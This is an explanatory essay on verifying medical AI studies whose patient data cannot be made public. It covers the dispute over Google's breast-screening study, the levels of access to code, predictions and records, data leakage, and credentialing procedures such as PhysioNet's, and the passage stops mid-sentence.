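# Controlled access for independent investigators to verify medical AI studies whose data cannot be public

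## The dispute over Google's breast-screening study

Medical AI systems learn from patient records such as scans, laboratory results, doctors' notes and diagnoses. The researchers who build a system usually publish an article on how well it performed, but the records are confidential, so readers mostly have to take the figures on trust. One proposed remedy is controlled access, which lets approved people use restricted data or a restricted model under set conditions, without public release. Independent investigators, who are qualified and have no stake in the result or role in producing it, can then check the study.

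Many of the arguments for and against such a scheme came up in a 2020 exchange in the journal *Nature* about a breast-screening system from Google. *International evaluation of an AI system for breast cancer screening* (McKinney, Sieniek and colleagues, 2020), published that January, described software that reads mammograms, the breast X-rays used to find cancer early in women without symptoms. The system combined three neural networks, for single lesions, each breast and the whole case, and gave each woman a score for her risk of cancer. The UK mammograms came from OPTIMAM, an image database at the Royal Surrey hospital trust, and formed what the authors called a representative set. The US mammograms came from a hospital system and formed an "enriched" set, with a larger share of cancers than ordinary screening would find. Google held both sets under licence.

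To turn scores into decisions, someone must pick a threshold above which a woman comes back for more tests. Two numbers describe how good those decisions are: sensitivity, the share of women with cancer whom the system flags, and specificity, the share of women without cancer whom it clears. If 10 of 1,000 women have cancer, a system that flags 8 of the 10 and clears 940 of the other 990 has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of about 95%. Lowering the threshold catches more cancers but also frightens more healthy women, so each number means little without the other.

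Against the decisions that radiologists had originally made, McKinney and colleagues reported that the system cut false positives by 5.7 percentage points in the US data and 1.2 points in the UK data. It cut false negatives, the missed cancers, by 9.4 and 2.7 points. (A lower false-positive rate is the same thing as a higher specificity, and a lower false-negative rate the same thing as a higher sensitivity.)

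The team also compared the system with six radiologists, using a measure that does not depend on any one threshold. Plotting sensitivity against the false-positive rate at every threshold produces the receiver operating characteristic curve. The area under this curve, or AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen woman with cancer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen woman without. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. The system's AUC was 11.5 percentage points above the average radiologist's. The team then simulated the British practice in which two people read every mammogram, and estimated that the software could do 88% of the second reader's work with no meaningful loss of accuracy.

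### What the critics asked for

*Nature* received a formal objection on 1 February 2020, about a month after the paper came out, and published it in October. *Transparency and reproducibility in artificial intelligence* (Haibe-Kains, Adam and colleagues, 2020) argued that nobody outside Google could check whether these numbers were right, though it did not allege that any were wrong. In a press release from UHN (2020), the Toronto hospital network where he works, Benjamin Haibe-Kains called the study "beautiful" on paper and in theory, but said it had "little to no scientific value" if others could not learn from it.

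Code came first. McKinney and colleagues had kept back the code that trained the system because it had "a large number of dependencies on internal tooling, infrastructure and hardware". They offered a long written description instead, which they thought detailed enough for others to rebuild the system with public software. Haibe-Kains and colleagues replied that small differences in code can have marked effects on how a model trains and how it scores, and that prose cannot carry all of them. The prose also had holes. They went through the training settings for each of the three networks and listed what a would-be rebuilder would find:

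| Setting | Lesion model | Breast model | Case model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate (size of each correction during training) | Not given | 0.0001 | Not given |
| Learning-rate schedule (how that size changes over time) | Not given | Given | Not given |
| Optimizer (the rule for making corrections) | Stochastic gradient descent, plus momentum | Adam | Not given |
| Momentum (how far earlier corrections carry over) | Not given | Does not apply | Does not apply |
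| Batch size (examples per correction) | 4 | Unclear | 2 |
| Epochs (length of training) | Not given | 120,000 | Not given |

Of the sixteen entries that apply, eight are missing and one is unclear. The paper also lacks the settings for data augmentation, the random changes developers make to training images to keep a network from memorising them. These changes can affect a model's performance considerably.

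The critics said Google could have published the untidy code anyway, with documentation, packaged it in a container (a bundle of a program and everything it needs to run), or shown how the processing worked on a few artificial images. It could also have shared the trained model. They were more forgiving about the data, acknowledging that the law tightly regulates health information and crediting the paper for disclosing its licences. But if the images had to stay private, they wanted Google to release the model's prediction for each case along with the reference label, the recorded answer (such as a biopsy result) used to judge whether the prediction is right. An outsider can recompute the headline statistics from the predictions and labels.

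The critique's minimum demand is that, where a dataset cannot be shared with the whole scientific community, there should be a mechanism by which some "highly-trained, independent investigators can access the data and verify the analyses". It does not specify who would choose these investigators, where they would work or what they could publish if they failed to reproduce the results. The demand is modest, though, and harder to refuse than one for open data.

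### What Google conceded

Seven Google employees wrote the published reply, with McKinney again as first author. They conceded one point, that the original article had omitted training settings. They thanked the critics for spotting the omission and said they had supplied the settings in an addendum to the article, with more detail on data augmentation.

Google's researchers pointed out that anyone could already apply to use OPTIMAM, the larger of the two data sources, which Google had helped to fund. Another group had since published results on it. The US data came from a hospital system whose institutional review board, the committee that vets research on patients, had found little privacy risk in giving de-identified records to one trusted party. Releasing the records widely would change that assessment, and Google could not share them anyway because it did not own them.

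The Google team did not release the training code. They wrote that much of the system relied on software Google had already made public, and that the rest was of "scant scientific value" because it mostly moved data in and out and coordinated work across the company's own computers. This may well be true, but readers cannot check it. Code that moves data can also introduce data leakage, in which the model receives information during training or testing that it would not have in real use. If images of the same woman end up in both the training data and the test set (the cases developers set aside to measure performance), the score goes up, but the published text reads the same as it would without the leak.

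Google's authors had a stronger case for withholding the trained model. Regulators commonly treat such software as a medical device, and if anyone could download it, it could be used on patients without oversight. The law had not settled who is liable when an AI system contributes to harm. They added that developers have to recover their costs, as they do with drugs and scanners. A trained network's parameters may also reveal information about the patients whose data it learned from. The critics had anticipated this last argument and suggested differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise during training so that the finished model depends very little on any one person. Google's authors cited work on the same technique, but as a sign that the problem was still being researched.

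These objections to public release apply much less to access for a few named people who work under contract and cannot take a copy of the model, since no clinic would be using it and no stranger would be attacking its parameters. The objection about the licence still holds, because Google could not give anyone access to the US records on its own authority. But the review board had already assessed the risk of giving access to one outside party, Google, and approved it. The reply does not explain why the board could not have assessed a second.

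The reply does not address that proposal or the request for predictions and labels. The offer of OPTIMAM only partly satisfies the critics' requests. A successful applicant gets British mammograms but not Google's model or its scores for those images, and so cannot repeat the comparison that made the news.

### Why patient data stay closed, and why code is another matter

Consent is usually the first obstacle to making patient data public. Patients give information to get treatment, and if they agree to research, they do so for particular purposes. Sometimes the law replaces individual agreement with a right to refuse. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (Kelly, Wilson and colleagues, 2026) reports that the NHS Confidentiality Advisory Group approved an opt-out arrangement under section 251 of the NHS Act 2006 when a later version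 of Google's system ran at two London screening services in 2023 and 2024. Forty-three women opted out. The rest let a specific project use their mammograms, which can hardly be read as permission to post them online.

Privacy law also limits data sharing. In the United States, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA) restricts what hospitals may disclose. Wu, Wu and Sun (2026), in *Bridging the Reproducibility Divide*, name HIPAA and patient confidentiality among the main reasons why researchers cannot share their training data. HIPAA stops restricting records once someone has properly removed the identifying details, but patients may still be re-identified. Someone who knows a neighbour's age, her hospital and the month of her operation may need only one unusual diagnosis to find her row in a table without names. Nobody can recall a dataset after publication, so it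 has to stay safe against whatever other data appear later. Synthetic records, which imitate real ones statistically, avoid this risk but tend to lose rare diseases and unusual combinations of treatment, as Wu and colleagues note. They also cannot be used to check a published result, because that result came from the real patients.

Many of the other obstacles to sharing data come from licences and money. A company that has obtained records from a hospital seldom has the right to pass them on, and a hospital that can charge for its archive, or trade access for a share in a product, has little reason to give it away. These obstacles are easier to remove than privacy statutes, because a hospital can amend a licence to give a handful of investigators access.

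Patient privacy is rarely a reason to withhold code, because a training script contains instructions and normally no patient data. Wu and colleagues write that sharing code generally poses no privacy risk, and Haibe-Kains and colleagues had already warned against using data privacy to distract from the duty to release it. Researchers withhold code to protect commercial secrets, to avoid the work of cleaning it up or, probably most often, because nobody insists on its release. In *Code Sharing In Prediction Model Research*, Sounack, Giancotti and colleagues (2026) examined 3,967 articles on clinical prediction models, all of which cited a standard reporting guideline, and found that 12.2% shared code. Of the 71 journals with more than ten articles in the sample, 17 had no articles that shared code, while *npj Digital Medicine*, whose editors reserve the right to reject a manuscript if important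 code is unavailable, reached 57.1%. Patient privacy does not explain this gap, and editorial policy may not explain all of it, because journals attract different kinds of authors.

The trained model falls between data and code, since it is software that carries traces of patients. It is also what an outsider needs most. *Availability and transparency of artificial intelligence models in radiology* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) explains that training code without the original images and settings will not recreate the model, and that even similar images do not guarantee similar performance. The paper examined 113 deep-learning studies from five leading radiology journals in 2022, of which 25 provided training code and 13 (11.5%) provided a model that others could run.

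### Reproduction, reanalysis and external validation

Verifying Google's US result, a drop of 5.7 percentage points in false positives, may mean any of three tasks, which need different materials.

In a reproduction, investigators rerun the original analysis on the same American mammograms and labels, using the same threshold and Google's own procedure, to see whether they also get 5.7. In a reanalysis, they keep the mammograms but choose the methods themselves. They might count as cancers only those that appeared within one year, move the threshold, or leave out women whose records look incomplete, and see whether the advantage over radiologists holds. In an external validation, they test the finished model on women from a different source, such as a screening programme in Norway.

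Other writers label these differently. The Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* calls usage in the field "kind of a mess" and uses "robustness" for the question a reanalysis answers. Wu and colleagues use "technical reproducibility" for getting the same results from the same code and dataset, and treat it as the foundation for everything else.

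Failure means something different for each kind of check. If a reproduction fails, there is probably a mistake in the code or the article. If a reanalysis fails, the finding depended on a choice that the authors could reasonably have made differently. A model that fails external validation may still come from an honest and accurate study, because the new hospital has different machines and patients. A flawed study can also pass a reproduction. If it has data leakage, repeating the same procedure on the same data will give the same inflated score.

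The best counts of how often reproductions succeed come from social science. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* reports that researchers tested 143 papers and reproduced the published result at least approximately for 74% and precisely for 54%. Those figures were 91% and 77% when the original authors had shared both data and code, but 38% and 11% when the researchers had to rebuild the dataset from public sources. Medical AI may differ, and authors who share may also be more careful. Still, the low figures may reflect the difficulty of rebuilding a dataset more than errors in the papers, which is a reason to give investigators access to the original records. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) describes a large trial of this idea, in which at least five analysts per study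 independently reanalysed the original data behind one claim from each of 100 studies.

Google's later work shows how much an analyst's choice can matter. Kelly and colleagues tested version 1.2 of the system on 115,973 women from five NHS screening services. When they counted all cancers found at the screening visit, between visits or at the next visit, over 39 months, the system's sensitivity was 0.541, against 0.437 for the first human reader. When they counted only the cancers found at the screening visit, the system's sensitivity was 0.913 for the same women and software. Neither figure is wrong, but a reader who sees only one could be misled.

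The same study provides some external validation. Kelly and colleagues replaced any woman whose images had helped to train or test the system, though the need to do so suggests that some of the five services had supplied development data. The system's specificity was slightly below the first reader's (0.943 against 0.952), which in a group of this size means roughly a thousand more healthy women flagged. In the London deployment, where the software's readings did not affect anyone's care, it initially flagged 11.3% of women for recall at one service and 12.3% at the other. These rates were two to three times the first reader's, and the team had to reset the system's thresholds. Its AUC stayed at 0.98 throughout, which means that it still ranked women well by how likely they were to have cancer, but its initial thresholds flagged too many of them.

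This is much better evidence about the technology than existed in 2020. It does not settle the 2020 dispute, because the software is a later version, the patients are different and Google staff are among the authors.

### How common private data are

Wu and colleagues collected 2,610 papers on AI in healthcare from 2018 to 2024, 528 from three specialist conferences and 2,082 from PubMed, the main index of medical literature. They used a program to search each paper for the names of well-known public datasets and for links to code-sharing sites. By this measure, private data accounted for roughly 65 to 75% of dataset use over the period. About 60 to 70% of the conference papers used public data, compared with 25% of the PubMed papers. Fewer than a fifth of the PubMed papers linked to any code. Overall, 74% of papers relied on private data or did not share their code.

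The private-data figure is probably too high. The program counts a paper as private when it recognises no public dataset in it, so a paper that uses only public datasets missing from the program's list is wrongly counted as private. Wu and colleagues checked 30 papers by hand and found that half used public data, whereas the program had found a third. For code, the two methods agreed, at 23%. Because the sample is small, the true share of papers using public data could be anywhere from about a third to two-thirds. The evidence supports only a rough estimate that between half and three-quarters of papers use private data.

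Even the low end of that range is far from what computer scientists are used to. Coakley, Snelleman and colleagues (2026), in *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research*, used a language model to read 56,800 papers from five leading general AI conferences. They found that the share of empirical papers without an open dataset fell from 32% in 2014 to 9% in 2024, while the share with open code rose from 13% to 69%. The two studies measured openness differently, so the exact gap between the fields is uncertain, but the difference in method is unlikely to account for all of it.

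Much of what the field calls public data is already under controlled access, and private datasets differ in that outsiders have nowhere to apply. The list of public datasets that Wu and colleagues searched for includes MIMIC, a collection of hospital records from Boston, and UK Biobank, which holds health data on half a million British volunteers. To use either, researchers must apply and accept a contract on what they may do with the data, and they lose access if they break it. OPTIMAM also takes applications, but it is not on the list, and Wu and colleagues give Google's breast-screening model as their example of a result that private data make nearly impossible to verify.

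## What an investigator can check with each kind of access

Two investigators can both have access to a private study and still be able to check very different things. One might have a spreadsheet of the model's answers, while the other can open the hospital's own records. The options form a ladder with five rungs:

1. the published paper alone
2. the model's prediction for each case, with the reference label
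3. the ability to run cases through the model
4. the code and the prepared data
5. the raw source records, with the steps by which the researchers selected their patients.

Higher rungs usually require the data holder to reveal more private or commercially secret information. For each of seven common problems, the table gives the lowest rung at which an investigator has a good chance of catching it.

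| Problem | Lowest rung that usually exposes it | Why it stays hidden below |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic errors | Paper, if it prints the counts; otherwise predictions and labels | Nobody can recompute a percentage without its counts |
| Weak subgroups | Predictions and labels, plus each patient's age, sex, hospital and so on | A good average can hide a bad result for a small group |
| Selective reporting | Predictions and labels for missing measures; code and its history for missing models | The paper contains only what the authors chose to print |
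| Data leakage | Code and prepared data, with patient identifiers | An inflated score looks like any other score |
| Bad labels | Source records | A wrong label looks like a right one |
| Excluded cases | Selection steps and source records | A missing patient has no row in the file |
| Fabricated records | Source records, straight from the hospital | Invented data can be perfectly consistent |

### The paper alone

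Readers who have only the article can check a fair amount if the authors print their counts. Büyükdoğan, Sarıtaş and colleagues (2026), in *YOLO11m-Based Artificial Intelligence Versus Orthopaedic Physician Panels*, tested a model that looks for tears in the rotator cuff, the group of tendons around the shoulder joint. The reference labels came from keyhole surgery, in which the surgeon sees the tendons directly. The model was right about 217 of 258 patients, or 84.1%, and the article breaks the result down:

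| Surgeon's finding | Model: intact | Model: partial tear | Model: full tear | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 55 | 4 | 1 | 60 |
| Partial tear | 8 | 61 | 17 | 86 |
| Full tear | 1 | 10 | 101 | 112 |

Anyone can check that 55, 61 and 101 add up to 217. The breakdown also shows that the model was weak on partial tears, recognising only 61 of 86 (71%).

A close reading also turns up some oddities. The article reports 186 women and 72 men, and also 186 right shoulders and 72 left ones, which may be a coincidence or a copying error. Twelve doctors read the same scans for comparison, working independently but grouped into panels of three. The three junior residents agreed unanimously on 252 of the 258 patients, but their panel was wrong about 85, so all three must have picked the same wrong answer for at least 79 patients. That is possible, because they all saw the same limited view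 of the shoulder, but an investigator would want to see the individual ratings. Büyükdoğan and colleagues write that the complete set was not available for verification. They also withdrew their earlier figures on how consistently the doctors read the scans, because they could not retrieve some of the records and could not reconcile other figures with the votes.

A reader can sometimes detect data leakage from a paper's list of inputs. Ramadan and Liu (2025), in *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage of Same-Admission Clinical Outcomes*, examined models that use diagnosis codes from a hospital stay to predict events during that same stay, such as death. Hospitals finalise these codes only after discharge. A patient might arrive with unexplained stomach pain and die days later of septic shock from appendicitis. On the first day a doctor would know only about the pain,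 but a model given the final codes would also have the diagnosis of septic shock. Ramadan and Liu found in a literature review that the practice is common. A reader who understands hospital billing can spot it from the paper, but most other forms of leakage can't be detected from the text.

### Predictions and reference labels

The next rung is the file that Google's critics asked for in 2020, with a row for each case. Take an invented test set that includes 100 women with cancer, of whom the model finds 85. An investigator counts the rows and confirms a sensitivity of 85%. She can also check the margin of error with the Wilson interval, a standard way to find the range of true values that fit a count reasonably well. If p is the observed share, n the number of cancers and z is 1.96 (for 95% confidence), the limits are

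(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

which gives about 77% to 91%. If the article reports these numbers, the file confirms them.

Now suppose that 20 of the 100 cancers belong to women who also had scans in the training data, and that the model found all 20. It found 65 of the other 80, or 81%, with an interval of about 71% to 88%. An investigator cannot detect the overlap from the predictions and labels, because the file has the same 100 rows and the same 85 detected cancers whether or not some of the women appear in the training data. The interval doesn't help either, because it accounts only for chance variation in which patients are sampled. A larger test set with the same proportion of overlap would have a narrower interval, but its result would be just as inflated.

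To find the overlap, the investigator needs a patient identifier in each row of the test data and the list of identifiers from the training data. The hospital can replace names with codes, as long as each patient gets the same code in both files. Matching the two lists shows that the model was right in 20 out of 20 cases from patients in the training data and 65 out of 80 from new patients. If the overlap made no difference, there would be only about a 3% chance of all 15 misses falling among the new patients, so the model has probably memorised something about the patients it was trained on. The investigator does not have to prove this, because only the 80 cases from new patients count if the article claims to measure performance on new patients.

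Even without identifiers, the file can help an investigator detect selective reporting. If it contains the model's scores as well as its yes-or-no answers, she can move the threshold, recompute the AUC and calculate measures that the authors left out. If it has columns for age or hospital, she can look for groups in which the model does badly. But she cannot see whether the authors dropped a test set because the result was poor, or trained other models that they never mentioned. She also has to trust that every label is correct, and she has no proof that the predictions came from the model, since anyone could make up a file that matches the reported results.

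### Running cases through the model

An investigator who can query the model can settle that last doubt by submitting the original scans and comparing its answers with those in the file. In the rotator-cuff study, Büyükdoğan and colleagues state that the material they supplied does "not permit independent reproduction of all 258 case-level classifications". The development team keeps the trained model and the program that runs it as commercially sensitive property, and did not make the working system available for independent evaluation while the article was being revised. Readers got images from one example patient and a summary of the authors' own audit. An outsider could still have checked all 258 answers on a supervised computer without receiving the model or its code.

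Investigators can also alter the scans. If they cover up the tumour and the score barely changes, the model must be responding to something else in the image. Wu and colleagues describe research in which models trained on patients from several hospitals learned to recognise which hospital system an image came from. This can look like medical skill if one hospital treats sicker patients. Careful querying can expose such a shortcut even when the training data are closed.

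Querying reveals much less about how the developers arrived at the published score. Neural networks often assign higher confidence to cases they trained on, which hints at leakage, but they also assign high confidence to easy cases. The investigator must also trust that the company is running the version described in the paper, unless someone recorded a digital fingerprint of the model file at the time of the study.

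### Code and prepared data

Prepared data are the original records after researchers have selected, cleaned and formatted them. An investigator who has the prepared data and the code can fully reproduce the study's analysis. Reading the code may be more valuable than running it, because mistakes in the code are often in steps that the article describes correctly.

Access to the code could matter for one step in the rotator-cuff study. The team turned each scan's 17 to 21 slices into a ten-second video of 300 frames, so each slice filled roughly 14 to 18 consecutive frames. The study's rule allowed the model to diagnose a full tear only if it detected one on two adjacent slices. A program that mistakenly compared adjacent frames would usually count the same slice twice and accept a tear detected on only one slice. The authors' audit reports that all 119 full-tear diagnoses met the rule as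 intended. This may well be right, but outsiders cannot confirm it without the code.

Data leakage is the main reason to insist on this rung. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, collected reviews from 17 fields that had together found leakage in 294 papers, and sorted the errors into eight types. Four of them arise when researchers fail to keep training and test data apart:

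- They have no separate test set.
- They prepare both sets together, for example by filling in missing values with averages taken across the two.
- They choose the model's inputs by looking at both sets.
- They leave duplicates that land on both sides.

The fifth type is an input that reveals the answer, such as a list of blood-pressure drugs in a model that predicts high blood pressure. In the other three types, the test set does not match the claim because it contains data from before the training period, shares patients with the training set, or leaves out some of the people the claim is about.

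Kapoor and Narayanan think 294 is an undercount, because most of the reviews examined only the text of the papers. They also reran the analyses in a group of political science papers that had reported that complex models predicted civil wars much better than logistic regression, a decades-old statistical method. After they fixed the leaks, the complex models did not do substantially better. The Princeton University web page *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, which the two researchers maintain, adds that nobody could have caught these errors by reading the papers. By May 2024 their list had grown to 648 papers in 30 fields. The total is a poor measure of how common leakage is, because the list includes only reviews that found problems.

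Leakage can greatly inflate the accuracy reported in medical studies. *Data Leakage in Deep Learning for Alzheimer's Disease Diagnosis* (Young, Gates and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 44 studies. The 27 that had clearly kept each patient's scans on one side of the split between training and test data reported accuracies of 66 to 90%, while those at high risk of leakage reported 95 to 99%. Leakage may not explain the whole gap, because the studies had different patients and tasks. But in one of them, accuracy fell from 94% to 66% when the researchers split the data by patient. High-risk methods seem to have become less common, falling from two-thirds of studies in 2016–2019 to under a tenth in 2022–2023, although the earlier period contained only three studies.

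*Near-duplicate contamination inflates brain MRI benchmark performance* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller effect from a narrower leak. It compares the same network trained on each of two collections of brain images with the same size and mix of tumours, one of which included near-copies of test images. The near-copies raised accuracy by 2.6 percentage points, from 96.5%. The share of meningiomas (a common and mostly benign tumour) that the model recognised rose by 7.5 points, so a small change in overall accuracy can hide a larger one for a particular disease.

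Huang and colleagues could not measure how many patients appeared in both the training and test sets, because their public dataset of 6,000 images has no patient identifiers. They tried to match images from the same patient by visual similarity, but when they tested this method on another dataset that did have identifiers, it found only 5.8% of same-patient pairs. The method is also prone to false alarms. In a dataset that researchers had split strictly by patient, the same kind of comparison still found near-duplicates for 60% of test images. Patient overlap is therefore easier to audit in a private dataset with coded identifiers than in a public one without them.

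Identifiers only help if someone uses them. *MalariaNet* describes a public set of 27,558 images of blood cells, cut from about 200 patients' slides, with the slide's identifier in every filename. Researchers still tend to divide the images at random, so cells from one slide end up in both training and testing. The MalariaNet team did the same in the first version of its study. Readers often can't tell from an article how the data were divided. *Deep Learning for the Assessment of Alveolar Bone Loss on Intraoral Radiographs*, a review of software for dental X-rays, found that only four of 16 publications confirmed a split by patient.

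### Selection steps and source records

An investigator who has only the prepared dataset can reproduce a study's results exactly without learning how many hard cases the researchers left out. Kapoor and Narayanan mention a study on predicting autism that excluded borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose. Nearly all the studies in the dental review excluded poor-quality images, which made their test cases easier than those in everyday practice.

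Researchers have tested published descriptions of patient selection by trying to rebuild the same groups from shared databases. In *Reproducibility in critical care*, Johnson, Pollard and Mark (2017) rebuilt the groups for 38 experiments from 28 studies that predicted deaths among intensive-care patients in MIMIC, the Boston hospital database. In half of the experiments, the rebuilt group was at least 25% larger or smaller than the published one. In the worst mismatch, the rebuilt group had 21,969 patients and the published figure was 10,202. They had already excluded two studies whose criteria were too complex to reproduce.

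The mismatches mostly had ordinary causes. Authors did not say how long a patient had to stay in intensive care to be included, or how they handled readmitted patients. Some who studied deaths within a year seem to have excluded patients who died in hospital without saying so, perhaps because they thought it was obvious. One of the closest matches, 10,696 against 10,066, was for a study whose first author had described the selection in a doctoral thesis. Part of the mismatch may have arisen because some of the original studies used an earlier, smaller version of the database.

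*Leveraging MIMIC Datasets for Better Digital Health* (2025) lists unclear group definitions and documentation among the problems that persist in MIMIC research. AI agents can now do much of the work of rebuilding a patient group, but they still have to guess any rule that the original study did not report. *VirtualTrialHarness* (2026) reports that agents built eight patient groups from a sample of 1,000 people in MIMIC, and all eight matched the reference versions exactly. However, the system had been developed on these same tasks, and the instructions supplied the thresholds and time windows.

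A study's finding can hold even when an investigator cannot reproduce all its numbers. *Reproducibility of real-world evidence studies using clinical practice data* (Wang, Sreedhara and colleagues, 2022) repeated 150 studies of medical treatments using the same databases as the originals. In 21% of them, the original and repeated patient groups differed in size by more than a factor of two. The original and repeated estimates of the treatments' effects still had a correlation of 0.85, and the typical ratio between them was 1.0, with a range of 0.3 to 2.1. Wang and colleagues also checked the reporting in 250 papers and found only three that were complete enough to avoid assumptions in every main category of study design.

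In one of the repeated studies, the death rate came out higher because the data had changed. The supplier had updated its records for past years and added many older, sicker patients. An investigator therefore needs a frozen copy of the data the authors used. A login to the current database may not be enough, even under the same licence.

*Assessing the reproducibility of American College of Surgeons National Surgical Quality Improvement* (Ogunsola, Marinier and colleagues, 2025) was a smaller study with worse results. The team obtained the registry data behind 11 papers on smoking and joint replacement and repeated the analyses. Sample sizes differed by up to 48%, and the conclusions of seven papers changed at least in part. Of 268 estimates of risk, 34 switched from harmful to protective or the reverse. A single statistician did the work and had to fill in steps the papers left out, so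 some of the differences may come from those choices rather than from errors in the papers. Neither of the last two projects dealt with AI, but an AI study of hospital records has to select its patients in much the same way.

Source records also allow an investigator to check the labels. Hospitals record diagnosis codes mainly for billing, and *Challenges and Recommendations for Electronic Health Records Data Extraction and Preparation* warns that the codes can overstate a condition, miss it or list one that a doctor only considered. If the prepared data mark a patient as having had sepsis, the investigator needs her notes and laboratory results to check whether she did. For imaging studies, a radiologist can already reread the scans at the previous level of access, but a second reading cannot confirm a diagnosis the way a biopsy can.

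The labels in the rotator-cuff study came from surgeons' written reports. The surgeons had seen the MRI scans before they operated, which may have influenced what they found or how they described it. The dataset also lacks the time between scan and operation, and a reliable count of the patients the team considered before arriving at 258. The hospital's archive presumably still has both dates, so an investigator with access to it might be able to work out the time between them. The doctors' repeat readings are also missing, and if those records are lost, no level of access would let an investigator check them.

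Fabricated records are the hardest problem, because the code can run on invented patients without an error and produce plausible results. To catch them, an investigator has to pick a sample of rows and trace each one to the hospital's own systems without relying on the authors. Nobody had done this when leading journals published studies based on data from the company Surgisphere in 2020.

### What a perfect reproduction leaves open

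An investigator who gets everything she asks for may reproduce every number in the paper. Wang and colleagues point out that the finding can still be invalid because of how the researchers chose the patients, measured the outcome or designed the study. Kapoor and Narayanan would therefore count any error that changes a paper's findings as a failure of reproducibility, even if the authors' code and data produce the same numbers. This standard is sensible, but it requires the investigator to judge the analysis as well as repeat it.

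Wu and colleagues note that getting the same result from the same data does not guarantee that it will hold in a new setting, such as a hospital where doctors record diagnoses differently. They add that a model may be worth having even if it works for only some patients, as long as people know which ones. Few researchers test their models in new settings. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* covered 572 studies of AI in intensive care, of which only 84 included external validation.

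Accuracy also does not show that a model benefits patients. Vollmer, Mateen and colleagues (2020), in *Machine learning and artificial intelligence research for patient benefit*, observe that the vast majority of published clinical prediction models are never used, partly because their predictions would not change any particular decision. They also criticise the published evaluations of Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments, for measuring how often it agreed with the patient's own doctor. A system that always agreed with the doctor would score 100% without changing anyone's treatment. An investigator could reproduce the agreement rate exactly and still not know whether patients lived longer.

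In the rotator-cuff study, the doctors watched a ten-second video twice. They could not pause it or zoom in, and they had no medical history or other views of the shoulder. The model beat both panels of residents under these conditions, but residents normally have the full scan and can examine the patient. Büyükdoğan and colleagues say that their findings do not establish a benefit from AI-assisted reading. To test for one, researchers would have to compare patients whose doctors used the model with similar patients whose doctors did not, and the 258 old cases contain no such comparison.

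## Choosing the investigators and setting their terms

An investigator can't see any of this material until the data holder agrees. Most data holders designed their access procedures for new studies, and someone who wants to check an old study usually has to follow the same procedures.

### From application to approval

PhysioNet, the website that distributes the MIMIC hospital records, lets anyone download most of its datasets. For MIMIC and other sensitive ones, PhysioNet's *What is credentialing?* describes two checks. In the first, credentialing, applicants describe themselves and their research, and a staff member decides whether they have a legitimate interest in the data. An institutional email address helps avoid delays. PhysioNet may also write to a reference and wait for the reply. Students and postdoctoral researchers give their supervisor's name, according to the instructions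 for Georgia Tech's *April 16, 2026 BME-Sponsored Biomedical STAR-AI Hackathon*. For the second check, applicants take a free online course on research with human data and upload the report as proof of training.

After passing both checks, the applicant signs a data use agreement and downloads the files. Everyone applies individually, so a professor with access can't pass the data to her students. PhysioNet says approval typically takes one to two weeks and offers no fast track. Its staff review about 350 applications a week, according to Lyrasis, an organisation that serves libraries and archives.

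PhysioNet's *Credentialed Health Data Use Agreement 1.5.0* has only ten clauses. Users promise not to try to identify any person or institution in the data, not to share access, to keep the files secure and to use them only for lawful scientific research. They must report anything they notice that might identify a patient, and if they publish results, they must put their code in an open repository. Either side may end the agreement at any time, but the user's duties continue afterwards. No clause lets PhysioNet, or the hospital that supplied the records, read a user's findings before publication or object to them.

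This arrangement can take a study's researchers out of the decision. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Simulated patient systems powered by large language model-based AI agents*, used 1,500 MIMIC records to build software that plays a patient for medical students. The licence did not let them post the resulting dataset openly, so they put it on PhysioNet. A sceptic can apply for access there, with the same kind of training and agreement, without having to persuade the researchers.

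An investigator might also have to sign PhysioNet's *Contributor Review Health Data Use Agreement 1.5.0*, a contract between the applicant and the people who shared the data.

### Other ways of deciding

The most common alternative is a statement at the end of an article that the data are available on request. *Artificial intelligence-based approaches for advance care planning*, a review of AI tools that help doctors plan care with seriously ill patients, found such a statement in 15 of 41 studies. DigiRes Academy's *Data sharing (un)culture* found one in 21 of 46 articles on AI and cancer images. In *Multitask Deep Learning Model for Predicting Lymph Node Metastasis and Disease‐Free Survival* (2026), a study of software that examines bladder-cancer cells, the code is public, but anyone who wants the images has to email the corresponding author and sign an agreement. The article gives no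 deadline and does not define a reasonable request, so the corresponding author can decide both.

Some data holders give access only for verification. *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* (Zöller, Berger and colleagues, 2025) found that groups combining doctors with language models diagnosed more accurately than either alone. Its 2,133 written cases came from the Human Diagnosis Project (Human Dx), an online platform where doctors practise diagnosis. Human Dx commits to giving the full dataset to any researcher employed at an accredited academic institution, solely to verify and reproduce these results. Researchers may not train models on the cases, use them commercially or enter them into a commercial language model that learns from what people type.

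Human Dx says these limits exist because the cases represent patients seen in practice and the records show how well individual doctors performed. It also wants to keep the cases out of future models' training data, because leakage would ruin them as a test.

A hospital may instead judge each request separately. *Interstitial lung disease diagnosis and prognosis using an AI system* (Mei, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used scans and records from 449 patients in a Mount Sinai registry in New York. In 128 test patients, the system recognised 82.4% of cases of one common type of lung scarring, compared with 55.9% for a senior chest radiologist. But all the human readers had higher specificity, so an outsider might want the data to check whether the system would still recognise more cases at an equal false-positive rate.

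To get the data, she would write to the corresponding authors and state her purpose. Mount Sinai Innovation Partners, the hospital group's technology-transfer office, would assess the request, which may take up to a month. Her employer would then have to sign an agreement and promise to use the data only for non-commercial academic and educational purposes. The article does not list grounds for refusal or mention an appeal. *irAE-GPT*, a study of software that finds the side effects of cancer drugs in medical records, also restricts access to its data. Vanderbilt University Medical Center reviews each request, and applicants also need evidence of ethics approval.

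AI-READI, a diabetes dataset funded by the US National Institutes of Health, automates most of the process. Hallaj, Heinke and colleagues (2025), in *Open Data Sharing in Clinical Research and Participants Privacy*, describe five layers of protection:

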